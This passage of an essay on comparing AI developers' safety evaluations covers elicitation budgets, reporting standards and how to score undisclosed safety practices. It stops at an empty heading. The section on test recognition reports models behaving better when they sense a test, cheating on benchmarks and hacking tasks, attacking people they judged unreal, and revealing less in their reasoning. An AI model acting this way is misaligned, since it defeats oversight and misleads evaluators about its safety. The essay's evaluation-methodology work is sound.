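The format of a test can change how two models compare. The nonprofit SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI ran a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and its o3 and o1 models both scored 59%. SecureBio then tested the same two models with its recommended format, which requires them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores on the easier format may have hit a ceiling. OpenAI's figures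 alone would have suggested that o3 was no better than its predecessor.

Prompts also affect test results, as CAISI found when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics. An evaluator that uses a developer's recommended prompt for one model should look for recommended prompts for the others.

Evaluators can deal with effort in at least four ways.

*Equal effort* is the simplest policy to check and the easiest to defend to a developer that ranks last, but testers must decide what to equalise. Suppose A's model costs $10 per million tokens and B's costs $2. Then $100 buys 10 million tokens from A and 50 million from B, so giving each model the same budget is very different from giving each the same number of tokens. Money is probably the better unit for misuse, since it limits what an attacker can do. Whatever the unit, a test with equal effort can underestimate every model's ability by large, unknown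 amounts.

With *effort until returns flatten*, the evaluator tries to get close to each model's real ability. They might keep doubling the budget until two doublings in a row each add less than two percentage points. Models then get different amounts of effort, but under a rule the evaluator stated in advance. However, two points on a test of 200 tasks is only four tasks, and chance can easily create or hide a gain that small. A score can also level off with one set of tools and rise again with a better set.

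*Best effort for each developer* suits judging one developer's level of risk, where the worst mistake is to miss a dangerous ability. It is a poor basis for ranking developers, because A's engineers may help the evaluator for weeks while C offers no help.

AISI's system of three testing tiers has a similar effect. The lightest tier uses automated tests that take a few days. If the results are worrying, AISI moves on to one or two weeks of work that includes custom elicitation, and then, if necessary, to several weeks with experts. This is a sensible way to look for danger with limited staff, but it means testers work harder to draw out the capabilities of models that look dangerous early on, which tends to widen the gap between those models' scores and other models' scores. A score from the highest tier shouldn't appear beside one from the lowest without a label showing the tier of each.

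*Reporting the whole curve* means publishing each model's score at several levels of effort. Readers can then see which model is ahead at each level and whether the scores are still rising. If the curves cross, no single ranking holds at every level. This is the most expensive policy. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators already struggling with soaring computing costs and the pace of new releases. The policy also works better for tokens and attempts, which are easy to count, than for the skill of the staff.

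A reasonable compromise is to test every model at the same two budgets, one low and one high, and to report any further work on a particular model separately.

Under any of these policies, the evaluator should improve its prompts and tools on one set of tasks and calculate scores on another, as AISI does. Otherwise, a model may score well because the evaluator has adapted its methods to those tasks. If the evaluator did this only for A, the error would affect the comparison with B as well as A's score.

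### An example with two budgets

Suppose the evaluator gives A's and B's models a new test of 200 tasks. At the base budget, A's model solves 40 tasks (20%) and B's solves 60 (30%). The evaluator then runs A's model at sixteen times the base budget, and it solves 80 tasks (40%). The evaluator has no money left to run B's model at the higher budget.

B leads by ten points when both models are tested with equal effort, but A leads by ten in the headline scores. The small number of tasks doesn't explain the contradiction. If each score comes from a separate random sample of tasks, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2 to 18 points for B's lead at the base budget and roughly 1 to 19 points for A's lead in the headline scores. With more tasks, the evaluator could be surer of both leads, but B would still lead at equal effort and A would still lead in the headline scores.

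Sixteen times the budget is four doublings, so A's score rose an average of five points per doubling. The table shows what B's score might have been at the higher budget.

| | Base budget | Sixteen times the base budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, measured | 20% | 40% |
| B, if more budget doesn't help | 30% | 30% |
| B, if it gains half as many points as A | 30% | 40% |
| B, if it gains as many points as A | 30% | 50% |

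A's model is ahead at the higher budget only if B's model gains less than half as many points as A's did, and the evaluator has no evidence that it does. The evaluator can report that B's model led at the base budget and that A's reached 40% with much more help, but not which model is more capable at the higher budget. It could use a statistical correction for weak elicitation to estimate a likely range for B's score, though testing B's model at the higher budget would be better.

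The evaluator could have avoided this for the same money. If costs rise in proportion to the budget and the two models cost the same to run, its three runs (A at the base budget and at 16 times that, and B at the base budget) cost as much as 18 runs at the base budget. Testing both models at the base budget and at eight times that would have cost the same, since 2 × (1 + 8) = 18. The evaluator would have learned less about A's maximum ability but much more about which model was ahead.

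The relevant budget depends on the threat. The base budget may be realistic for a lone criminal, but a government could spend far more than sixteen times as much. If B's model is better at a low budget and A's at a high one, the two developers pose different risks, and the evaluator should report both results.

### Models that recognise a test

Even with the same tasks, tools and budget, a test may be unequal if one model recognises it as a test more often than another. This matters most in tests of behaviour, where a model may act better when it thinks it is being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it.

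Suppose A's and B's models both misbehave 20% of the time when they don't recognise a test and 5% of the time when they do. A's model recognises 80% of the tests and B's recognises 20%. If the tests each model recognises are otherwise typical, the evaluator will observe these rates:

A: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

B: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%

B looks twice as bad, although the two models would behave identically in real use if neither thought it was in a test.

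A small experiment on two Anthropic models found a difference of this kind. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. It therefore doubled the gap between the models, from 23 percentage points to 46.

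peralice calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days. On the wider benchmark that peralice was developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary coding test, and peralice's impression was that it lies and takes advantage of weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, the benchmark's threefold difference came mostly from how easily Fable 5.2 recognised that kind of test.

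An evaluator could correct for awareness if it knew how often each model recognised a test and how much that changed its behaviour. Anthropic has partly measured the first by reviewing records of its own behavioural tests, using tools that examine a model's internal workings and a second model as a judge. Awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. An outside evaluator without white-box access couldn't produce a figure comparable to the 43% for B or C.

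Most evaluators have to rely on what a model writes in its chain of thought, which may be getting less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch an AI system's misbehaviour were weakening in the models AISI tested before release. Some had weakened faster than AISI expected, according to the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). Monitors often work by reading a model's reasoning, and evaluators also look there for signs of test awareness. If one developer's model reveals less in its reasoning than another's, evaluators will miss more of the cases where the model recognised a test, and its good behaviour will look more trustworthy than it is.

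Access to models' reasoning also differs between developers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* excluded two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, from its analysis of how models reason about cheating because AISI couldn't see their full reasoning. The analysis included Anthropic's Opus 4.7, but that model rarely wrote any reasoning about the action that counted as cheating.

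The same study found that cheating can also make identical tests give unequal results. Every model examined sometimes tried to cheat on AISI's hacking tasks, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the testing software. The rates varied widely between models and didn't rise with ability. Undetected cheating inflates a model's score, so one developer's model can appear more capable than another's because it cheats more. AISI reads the records of its published tests to prevent this. Evaluators should apply one rule to every developer, such as counting a task as failed if the model cheated, and report how often each model tried to cheat.

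Experts can also disagree about whether test awareness explains a model's results. After the Mythos 5 incident, newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested caused the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important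 evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests it thinks the setting is simulated. Good behaviour in an obvious test deserves much less weight, particularly if the model is good at spotting tests.

The evaluator can run part of its behavioural test twice, once with an obvious sign that it is a test and once without, and publish both rates for each developer. If A's rate changes a lot and B's hardly changes, readers will know that A's better score may not carry over to real use.

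### Reporting the conditions of a test

Readers can check whether scores are comparable only if evaluators and developers publish the test conditions behind each one. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard called STREAM, a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological dangers. They think it would be fairly easy to extend to other areas, such as hacking.

Several items on the checklist concern comparability. A report should give the exact model version, the safeguards on during the test, and enough detail about elicitation for readers to understand what the testers did. It should also give the number of runs, the margin of error, results under alternative conditions, and a comparison with human performance. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report.

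Reed and colleagues used STREAM to review three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose companies whose reports were unusually detailed for the time. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report for at least one test, but the documentation of individual tests was much less complete. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, and the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

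None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation, so a reader couldn't tell whether a difference between two companies' scores came from the models or from the effort put into testing them. None included a sample benchmark question or specified what results would have disproved the company's conclusions.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google DeepMind gave margins of error, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Each company could have improved its report just by adding what another had included. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the review shows what the companies published without a common standard, and their later reports may be better.

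Even well-reported results are hard to compare when developers run different tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at eight developers in mid-2025 and found that Anthropic had reported ten biological risk evaluations for Claude Opus 4, compared with OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini. Four of the developers had published nothing about such tests. Outsiders rarely knew how one developer's model would do on another's test, except on a few public benchmarks, most of which were too easy by then. Results from different sets of tests can be linked only if the sets share some tasks or were run on some of the same models.

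STREAM also grades how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test was, so a thorough report of a weak test can score highly. But an evaluator comparing A, B and C could ask each developer to fill in STREAM's three-page template before the window closes. If A's entry shows that the filters were off and C's shows that they were on, readers will know not to compare the two scores.

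## Handling information a developer did not disclose

Some developers will leave parts of such a form blank, and others won't return it. To compare them, an evaluator needs a rule for handling the gaps, and its choice of rule can affect the result more than anything the developers disclosed. Redacted evidence doesn't raise this problem, because the evaluator has seen it.

### Ten safety practices

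Suppose the evaluator asks each developer about ten safety practices, such as outside testing before release and protection for whistleblowers, and counts them equally. Developer A answers all ten questions and follows six of the practices. Developer B answers five questions and follows four of those five practices. Developer C answers none.

B meets 80% of the practices it disclosed. Its full score is 40% if it fails the other five and 90% if it meets them all. A's 60% lies inside that range, so the evaluator can put either developer first by choosing a rule for scoring undisclosed practices. C's full score could be anything from 0% to 100%.

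| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count silence as failure | 60% | 40% | 0% | A first |
| Score only the disclosed practices | 60% | 80% | No score | B first |
| Best guess, if silence is unrelated to performance | 60% | 70% | 60% | B first |
| Best guess, if developers tend to hide failures | 60% | 54% | 27% | A first |
| Fill the gaps with A's results | 60% | 60% | 60% | Tie |
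| Report bounds | 60% | 40–90% | 0–100% | No order |
| Decline to rate anyone who discloses fewer than seven | 60% | Not rated | Not rated | No order |

Counting silence as failure is the hardest rule to exploit, because no developer can raise its score by hiding something. It also gives B and C the lowest scores they could deserve. Scoring only the disclosed practices is the easiest to exploit, because B could raise its score from 80% to 100% by withdrawing its answer about the one practice it admits to failing.

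To make a best guess at B's score, the evaluator has to estimate the probability q that B meets each practice it didn't disclose. B's expected score is then (4 + 5q)/10, which is higher than A's 60% when q is above 40%. Because the comparison depends on q, the evaluator should explain how they estimated it.

Suppose earlier audits found that developers meet 60% of these practices. If disclosure didn't depend on whether a practice was met, q would also be 60%, and B would score 70%. But developers probably disclose the practices they meet more often than the ones they fail. Suppose they disclose 80% of the practices they meet and only 20% of the ones they fail. Out of 100 practices, they would meet 60 and not disclose 12 of them, and they would fail 40 and not disclose 32 of them. They would therefore meet only 12 of the 44 undisclosed practices, or 27%, and B would score 54%, below A.

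An evaluator with deep access to A could estimate these disclosure rates by comparing what A has published with what its internal documents show. But B may be more secretive than A, so the evaluator should try several rates and report whether the risk ranking changes.

The evaluator could also fill the gaps with results from a similar developer. Suppose A meets four of the five practices that B disclosed and two of the other five. B also meets four of the five it disclosed, so copying A's other results gives B 60%, the same score as A. But this rule gives a developer credit for another developer's safeguards, so C would also get the same score as A without disclosing anything.

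Filling gaps in this way makes more sense when an outside factor, such as a law, gives companies a reason to behave alike. For example, according to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation because the company has no published safety framework.

Reporting bounds requires no assumption about whether a developer met the practices it did not disclose. It also shows how much more the evaluator could learn, since each further practice B discloses would narrow its range by ten points. Bounds can sometimes settle the order, although they do not here. If A had met all ten practices, it would have ranked above B regardless of what B had not disclosed, and C could at most have tied with A.

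Declining to rate a developer avoids guessing, but the evaluator has to decide how much disclosure is enough. If it required five answers instead of seven, it would have to rate B and would again need a rule for B's five unanswered questions. A developer that expects a poor score may also prefer not to be rated, and can avoid a rating by answering fewer questions.

### Why silence might be bad news

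Economists have an argument for the harshest rule. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost, and who may withhold information but may not lie.

Grossman's example is a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller states that it holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would get a better price by promising at least seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. Buyers who reason this way assume the worst quality consistent with what they have heard, so the seller does best by revealing the exact number, even if it is a monopolist that will never deal with the same buyers again.

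The reasoning also works in steps, as Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone above 2.9 would look better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 have the same reason to disclose. This continues until only the worst students, who have nothing to gain, stay silent. Economists call this *unravelling*. If it applied fully to B, all five of its undisclosed practices would be failures and its score would be 40%.

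In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts but can't misreport them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response to that is to disclose everything. Milgrom pointed out that this depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is withholding something.

A fixed list of questions makes omissions visible. If the evaluator asks about ten named practices, everyone can see that developer B skipped five. When B chooses the topics for its own safety report, readers may never think of those five practices, and so won't be sceptical about their absence.

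Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Suppose B had room for only five answers and chose its best five. One of them is a failure, so the five practices it left out would have to be failures too. But B's admission may mean that it doesn't choose its answers to look good, in which case its silence about the other practices is much weaker evidence against it. The admission therefore supports a score of 40% or one near 70%, depending on why B made it.

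The argument also works only if someone can check the statements. As Grossman notes, a doctor can easily prove which medical school he attended, but not that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Many statements about AI safety are also hard to prove. If an evaluator can't verify one of the four practices B claims to follow, it should treat that practice as undisclosed, which lowers the bottom of B's range from 40% to 30%.

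### Why it might not be

A developer may be silent because it doesn't know the answer. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. In the one Smith's lecture presents, outsiders can't tell whether a manager has any information, and a manager without any can't prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no news.

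Let p be the chance that a developer has no information about its own score, μ the average score of all developers, and T the score below which informed developers stay silent. Let F(T) be the share of developers with scores below T, and m(T) those developers' average score. The average score among silent developers is then

[pμ + (1 − p) F(T) m(T)] / [p + (1 − p) F(T)].

A developer whose score is exactly T gains nothing either way, so T must equal this average.

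Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a quarter of developers have never measured theirs. The threshold T, below which developers that know their scores stay silent, is then about 33. Out of 1,000 developers, 250 have no measurement and would score 50 on average. Of the 750 that know their scores, about 250 score below 33 and stay silent, and their average is about 17. The 500 silent developers therefore average about 33, well below the overall average of 50. But half of them have no score to hide, and an evaluator that gave all 500 a zero would badly underestimate them.

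A developer may leave out information because it doesn't have it, which is more plausible for some gaps than for others. Developers often haven't measured how well a safeguard works, as with Anthropic's checks on its training environments. But Developer B must know whether it lets outsiders test its models before release, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the omission of facts like that.

Disclosure can also harm a developer. A detailed account of its security might help an attacker, and an account of its research methods might help a competitor. Smith's lecture shows that if disclosure reduces a developer's payoff by a fixed amount c, measured in the same units as the score, developers stay silent when they score below a threshold T, where T − c equals the average score of those below T. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that average is T/2, so T = 2c.

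If disclosure hurts a developer as much as losing 30 points, every developer with a score below 60 will stay silent, including some that are better than average. The silent developers will average 30. If disclosure hurts only as much as losing 5 points, only those with scores below 10 will stay silent, and they will average 5.

The evaluator can make disclosure easier for developers by letting them answer in confidence and publishing only whether they meet each practice. It should also offer answers such as "we have not measured this", and check them where it has access. If a developer still leaves a question blank, there are fewer innocent explanations, so the evaluator can treat the blank as stronger evidence of an unfavorable answer.

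Some developers may not care about their rating. If C's customers never look at safety scores, C has little to gain from filling in a form, even if it would do well. C's refusal to answer anything may therefore be weaker evidence about any particular practice than B's decision to answer five questions and skip five.

Companies sometimes disclose bad news. Smith notes that managers publish pessimistic forecasts more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit. AI developers have similar motives, and reporting laws give them another reason to disclose.

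### Whether readers draw the inference

Readers may fail to treat silence as bad news even when it is. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which one player could disclose or withhold private information, and another had to act without knowing what the first had withheld.

The players with information disclosed it only when it was favourable. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other players to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback on their decisions.

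Regulators may be more suspicious than players in an experiment. But people who read reports on AI risk probably get less feedback than the players did, because they seldom find out what a developer withheld. If the evaluator leaves B's cell blank, many readers will probably think better of B than they should. "Asked twice, did not answer" fits in the same cell and is much harder to overlook. The evaluator should also print its own estimate of what the silence implies, since it has thought about the matter more than most readers will.

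The experiment also suggests that developers will notice how readers respond to missing information. If leaving information out doesn't hurt B, B has little reason to disclose it.

### Harsh scores or best guesses

An evaluator may want its ratings to be accurate and to encourage disclosure, but these aims conflict. As Shlegeris argues, if the evaluator uses its best guess for undisclosed information, any developer that is doing worse than expected is better off hiding it. In the ten-practice example, a guess of 27% gives B an expected 2.7 points for each failure it conceals, and only a guess of zero removes that reward completely.

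If the evaluator guesses zero, other people can't take its ratings at face value. Developers can also dismiss the ratings by claiming that the evaluator has no idea what is going on inside the company. Shlegeris suspects that this argument works especially well on a developer's own employees and on others with private information.

AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Stein-Perlman (2025), lost credibility with some people at Google DeepMind over its early security rating of Google. Those people are an important audience for a safety rating because they can press for changes from inside the company.

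Harsh scoring is also least fair on security, since companies have good reasons not to publish their defences. In a later version of the scorecard, Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 5% for security, the highest score of seven companies. Anthropic got 3% and the other five got zero. The standard was extremely demanding, because it required companies to be preparing to protect their models even against top-priority operations by the most capable hacking organisations. Even so, readers can't tell from a zero whether a company had made no such preparations or had kept them secret.

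Google DeepMind used a similar defence against other ratings in July 2025, when a spokesperson told TIME that recent reports had not taken all of its safety efforts into account. This may well have been true, but outsiders couldn't check it. In the same article, the founder of SaferAI criticised Google for releasing its Gemini 2.5 model without safety information. A company that withholds such information has little reason to complain when evaluators don't take it into account.

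Harsh scoring can become accurate if developers respond to it. If B knew that silence would count as failure, and disclosure had no downside, it would disclose every practice it followed, and any remaining gaps would be real failures, as in Grossman's result. Shlegeris thinks it may be difficult to persuade governments and others to accept assessments that assume the worst, but that evaluators should plausibly try. The case for trying is strongest where answers are easy to give and check, and weakest for security.

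Most evaluators would do better to publish a disclosure score alongside their best guess. Stein-Perlman scored developers separately on sharing information about risks, giving Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%. In the planning category, Google DeepMind came first with 26%, while OpenAI and xAI scored zero. Averaging the two categories would have hidden these differences.

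In a disclosure score, zero is the correct mark for information a developer did not disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that measures only transparency, marks one question about training data "Not disclosed" even though the developer had explained that it was withholding the details for security reasons. That reason may be good, but it doesn't reveal what the data were. B's disclosure score would be 50% and C's zero, and the evaluator could calculate both without guessing about either developer's safeguards.

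This doesn't remove the conflict altogether. Some readers will look only at the best guess, which B can still improve by hiding its failures. But if B does so, it will now get a visibly low score for disclosure.

### How credit rating treats issuers that don't take part

Credit rating agencies have faced this problem for decades. They grade how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts, usually at the borrower's request and expense. They also publish *unsolicited* ratings, which the borrower neither requested nor paid for. Gibert (2020), in *Solicited versus Unsolicited Ratings*, summarises evidence that unsolicited ratings were lower on average than solicited ones among Asian companies and among financial firms outside the United States.

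Weaker issuers may be less likely to ask for a rating, in which case low unsolicited ratings are deserved. Poon and Chan (2010), in *Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings*, found some support for this in Standard & Poor's ratings of non-financial companies from 1998 to 2003. Larger, more profitable and less indebted companies were more likely to seek a rating.

The other possibility is that agencies mark down issuers that don't take part. Gibert describes a study of international banks that Fitch rated in 2002, in which differences in the banks' finances couldn't explain why the unsolicited ratings were lower.

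Researchers can try to separate these explanations by looking at later defaults. Issuers with unsolicited ratings should default about as often as others with the same grade if their low ratings were deserved, and less often if the agencies were too harsh. *Rating opaque borrowers* (Bannier, Behr and Güttler, 2010) examined defaults among non-US borrowers between 1996 and 2006. For industrial companies, it found that excessive caution by the agencies might play a role, but it could not fully rule out that weaker companies had avoided requesting ratings. It could not rule this out for insurers either. For banks, Gibert reports that the study found lower default rates in the unsolicited group, which suggests that those ratings had been too low.

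So the evidence is mixed, and the answer may differ between industries. An evaluator of AI developers that marks C down for its silence would find it even harder to learn whether it had been too harsh, because severe AI failures are much rarer than defaults.

Rating agencies may also have a bad motive for being harsh. In the model in *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2014), unfavourable unsolicited ratings let an agency charge higher fees, because issuers know that it will punish those that refuse to pay. An AI evaluator that sells audits to developers and also rates developers that haven't hired it would have the same temptation. An evaluator that takes no fees could still use low ratings to pressure developers into giving it access. The public might benefit if that access improved its reports, but readers should know that the rating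 was partly a penalty.

The law can at least require agencies to disclose what a rating was based on. Article 10 of the European Union's regulation on credit rating agencies (2024) requires an agency to identify unsolicited ratings as such and to publish its policies on them. Each unsolicited rating must prominently state whether the issuer took part in the rating process and whether the agency had access to the issuer's accounts, management and other relevant internal documents. The agency must also use a clearly different colour code for these ratings, so that readers notice the difference even if they skip the text.

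A clear label lets investors decide how far to trust a grade that an agency produced from outside, but it doesn't make the rating accurate. The article also doesn't specify how agencies should score missing information. AI evaluators could adopt the same two statements immediately, since they already have the information needed to make them.

The evaluator would report that A took part, gave access to internal documents, and meets six of the ten practices. It would report that B took part but answered only five questions, and that B meets between four and nine practices. It would also give a best guess of about five for B, assuming B hides failures as often as other developers do. It would report that C declined to take part and gave no access, and would not score C's safety practices.

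## Combining unequal evidence into one judgement per developer

After deciding how to treat missing answers, an evaluator still has to turn a mixture of test scores, documents and incident records into one judgement for each developer. The methods medical researchers use to combine unequal studies of a treatment, known as *meta-analysis*, may help, but they usually estimate an average, while people comparing developers want to know how the developers differ.

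### Averages and partial pooling

In a typical meta-analysis, several teams have measured the effect of the same drug, and a reviewer averages their results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The simplest version assumes that every study measured the same true effect. A *random-effects* model allows the true effects to vary:

y_i ~ N(θ_i, s_i²)

θ_i ~ N(μ, τ²)

Study i reports the result y_i, with a standard error s_i (the typical size of its chance error). The studies' true effects, θ_i, follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The reviewer estimates μ by averaging the results with weights of 1/(s_i² + τ²).

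If each "study" is a developer, the overall mean μ is the risk at an average developer, which doesn't help us choose between developers A and B. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, raise a similar doubt about models that combine human and animal studies, because the overall mean seems relevant to neither humans nor animals.

The average may also be wrong. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* that a random-effects average is correct only if the studies' biases balance out, which they think is unlikely even in medicine. Weak elicitation always lowers AI models' scores, so averaging several developers' scores won't cancel the bias.

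Averaging makes more sense when the results are all about the same developer. If the evaluator has three tests of the same ability in developer A's model, it can average the results to get a better estimate for A, do the same for developer B, and then compare the two estimates.

A related method, *partial pooling*, produces a separate estimate for each developer. It moves every result towards the average, and it moves the least precise results furthest:

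estimate for developer i = λ_i y_i + (1 − λ_i) μ, where λ_i = τ² / (τ² + s_i²).

Suppose the evaluator measures how often each developer's model succeeds at harmful test tasks and records the results in *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. On this scale, a correction can't push a success rate below 0% or above 100%. A's model scores −2.0 (a 12% success rate) and B's model scores −2.6 (7%), each with a standard error of 0.2. C's model scores −3.0 (5%), but usage limits allowed only a few dozen attempts, so its standard error is 0.8.

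If τ is 0.4, the weighted average is −2.38, and partial pooling gives −2.08 for A, −2.56 for B and −2.50 for C. C's model no longer looks the safest, because its low score came from a small test and could easily have been luck.

This is a reasonable correction for chance, but it depends heavily on τ. If τ were 1, the estimates would be −2.59 for B and −2.79 for C, and C's model would look safest again. Three developers are far too few to show which value of τ is right. Deeks and colleagues describe how poorly the standard methods work with so few results. With two studies, one common method multiplies the standard error by 12.71 instead of the usual 1.96, which often makes the interval too wide to be useful.

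Partial pooling also assumes that nothing known about a developer predicts whether it is better or worse than average, but C's secrecy may. The method doesn't correct for bias either. If filters on C's product blocked some of the harmful tasks, its score was too low for a reason other than chance.

### Adjusting for a known bias

In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009), Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues developed a method for dealing with bias directly. They used it to reanalyse studies of an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. A British review had found 11 studies, only one of them a randomised trial, and official guidance relied mainly on the two that seemed most relevant. Turner and colleagues wanted to use more of the evidence without treating it all as equally sound.

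In their method, assessors first state precisely what question the evidence is supposed to answer. For each study, they then describe an ideal version, which does what the researchers intended without mistakes. Differences between the real study and the ideal one cause *internal bias*, and differences between the ideal study and the question cause *external bias*.

Suppose the evaluator wants to know what B's most capable internal model could do for a criminal who stole it, but has tested B's released model, with little elicitation. The ideal version of this test would use the released model with thorough elicitation, so the weak elicitation is an internal bias. The difference between the released and internal models is an external bias, which would remain however well the evaluator ran the test.

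Assessors estimate each bias as a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. Turner and colleagues chose this modest 67% range because people are better at judging such ranges than at judging ones that are meant to be nearly certain. The middle of the range is the expected bias, b_i, and half its width is roughly the standard deviation, σ_i. The adjustment is then simple:

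adjusted estimate = y_i − b_i

adjusted standard error = √(s_i² + σ_i²)

If a study has several independent biases, the assessors add up the expected values of the biases and, separately, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations).

In the pregnancy example, the adjustment barely changed the estimated benefit but almost tripled the variance of the estimate. The odds ratio (the odds of developing antibodies with the injection, divided by the odds without it) went from 0.28 to 0.25, and its 95% confidence interval widened from 0.17–0.46 to 0.11–0.56. The largest study, which had looked very precise, lost the most precision. But the evidence for the injection was still strong because the benefit was large.

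### How the ranking of A and B depends on the bias

The difference between A and B is much less robust. Before any adjustment, their scores differ by 0.6, with a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, which gives z = 0.6 / 0.28 = 2.1. If the two models were equally likely to succeed, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so B's model looks safer.

Now suppose the assessors think weak elicitation lowered B's score by 0.5, give or take 0.6. They expect no bias in A's score, give or take 0.2, because A's engineers helped with the test.

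A: −2.0 − 0 = −2.0, with standard error √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28

B: −2.6 + 0.5 = −2.1, with standard error √(0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.63

The gap is now 0.1, with a standard error of 0.69, so the estimates no longer support ranking one model above the other. Expressed as success rates, the estimates are 12% for A's model (95% interval 7% to 19%) and 11% for B's (95% interval 3% to 30%).

The next table shows how the result changes with the assumed bias in B's score. The first row has no adjustment. In the other rows, A's assumed bias is 0, give or take 0.2. The last column assumes normally distributed errors and no other information about the two models.

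| Assumed reduction in B's score | Gap between A and B | Standard error | Chance that B's model succeeds less often than A's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 0.6 | 0.28 | 98% |
| 0, give or take 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 93% |
| 0, give or take 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 81% |
| 0.5, give or take 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.5, give or take 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 56% |
| 1.0, give or take 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.69 | 28% |

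B's lead can fall short of the usual 95% standard even if the evaluator expects no bias. The lead meets it only if the standard deviation of the difference between the two biases is below about 0.12, and few evaluators could claim to know the effects of elicitation that precisely.

Even running an unlimited number of tasks would reduce the standard error of the gap only from 0.69 to 0.63, because nearly all the uncertainty is about bias. The evaluator would do better to retest B's model with more effort.

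The assumed bias should be based on some evidence. In the earlier example with two budgets, A's score rose from 20% to 40% when the evaluator used sixteen times the budget, an increase of about 1.0 in log-odds. An assumed bias of 0.5 for B is therefore plausible, although B's model may respond differently to extra effort. Villner and Bottai point out that relevant data on bias rarely exist for every study, so most adjustments rely partly on expert opinion. Any errors in that opinion carry over into the adjusted results.

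Assessors should also estimate the biases without seeing the scores. Someone who knows that B came out ahead, and doubts that it should have, could easily settle on an estimate just large enough to reverse the order.

The calculation so far treats the two biases as independent, but they may have a common cause, such as the evaluator's software. Turner and colleagues warn that ignoring shared biases makes an average look more precise than it is. Ignoring them makes a difference between two developers look less precise than it is, because shared biases partly cancel out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the biases of A and B, the standard error of the gap would be 0.60 instead of 0.69. This is a good reason to test all developers' models with the same tools, even if the tools are imperfect.

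### Comparing through a shared reference model

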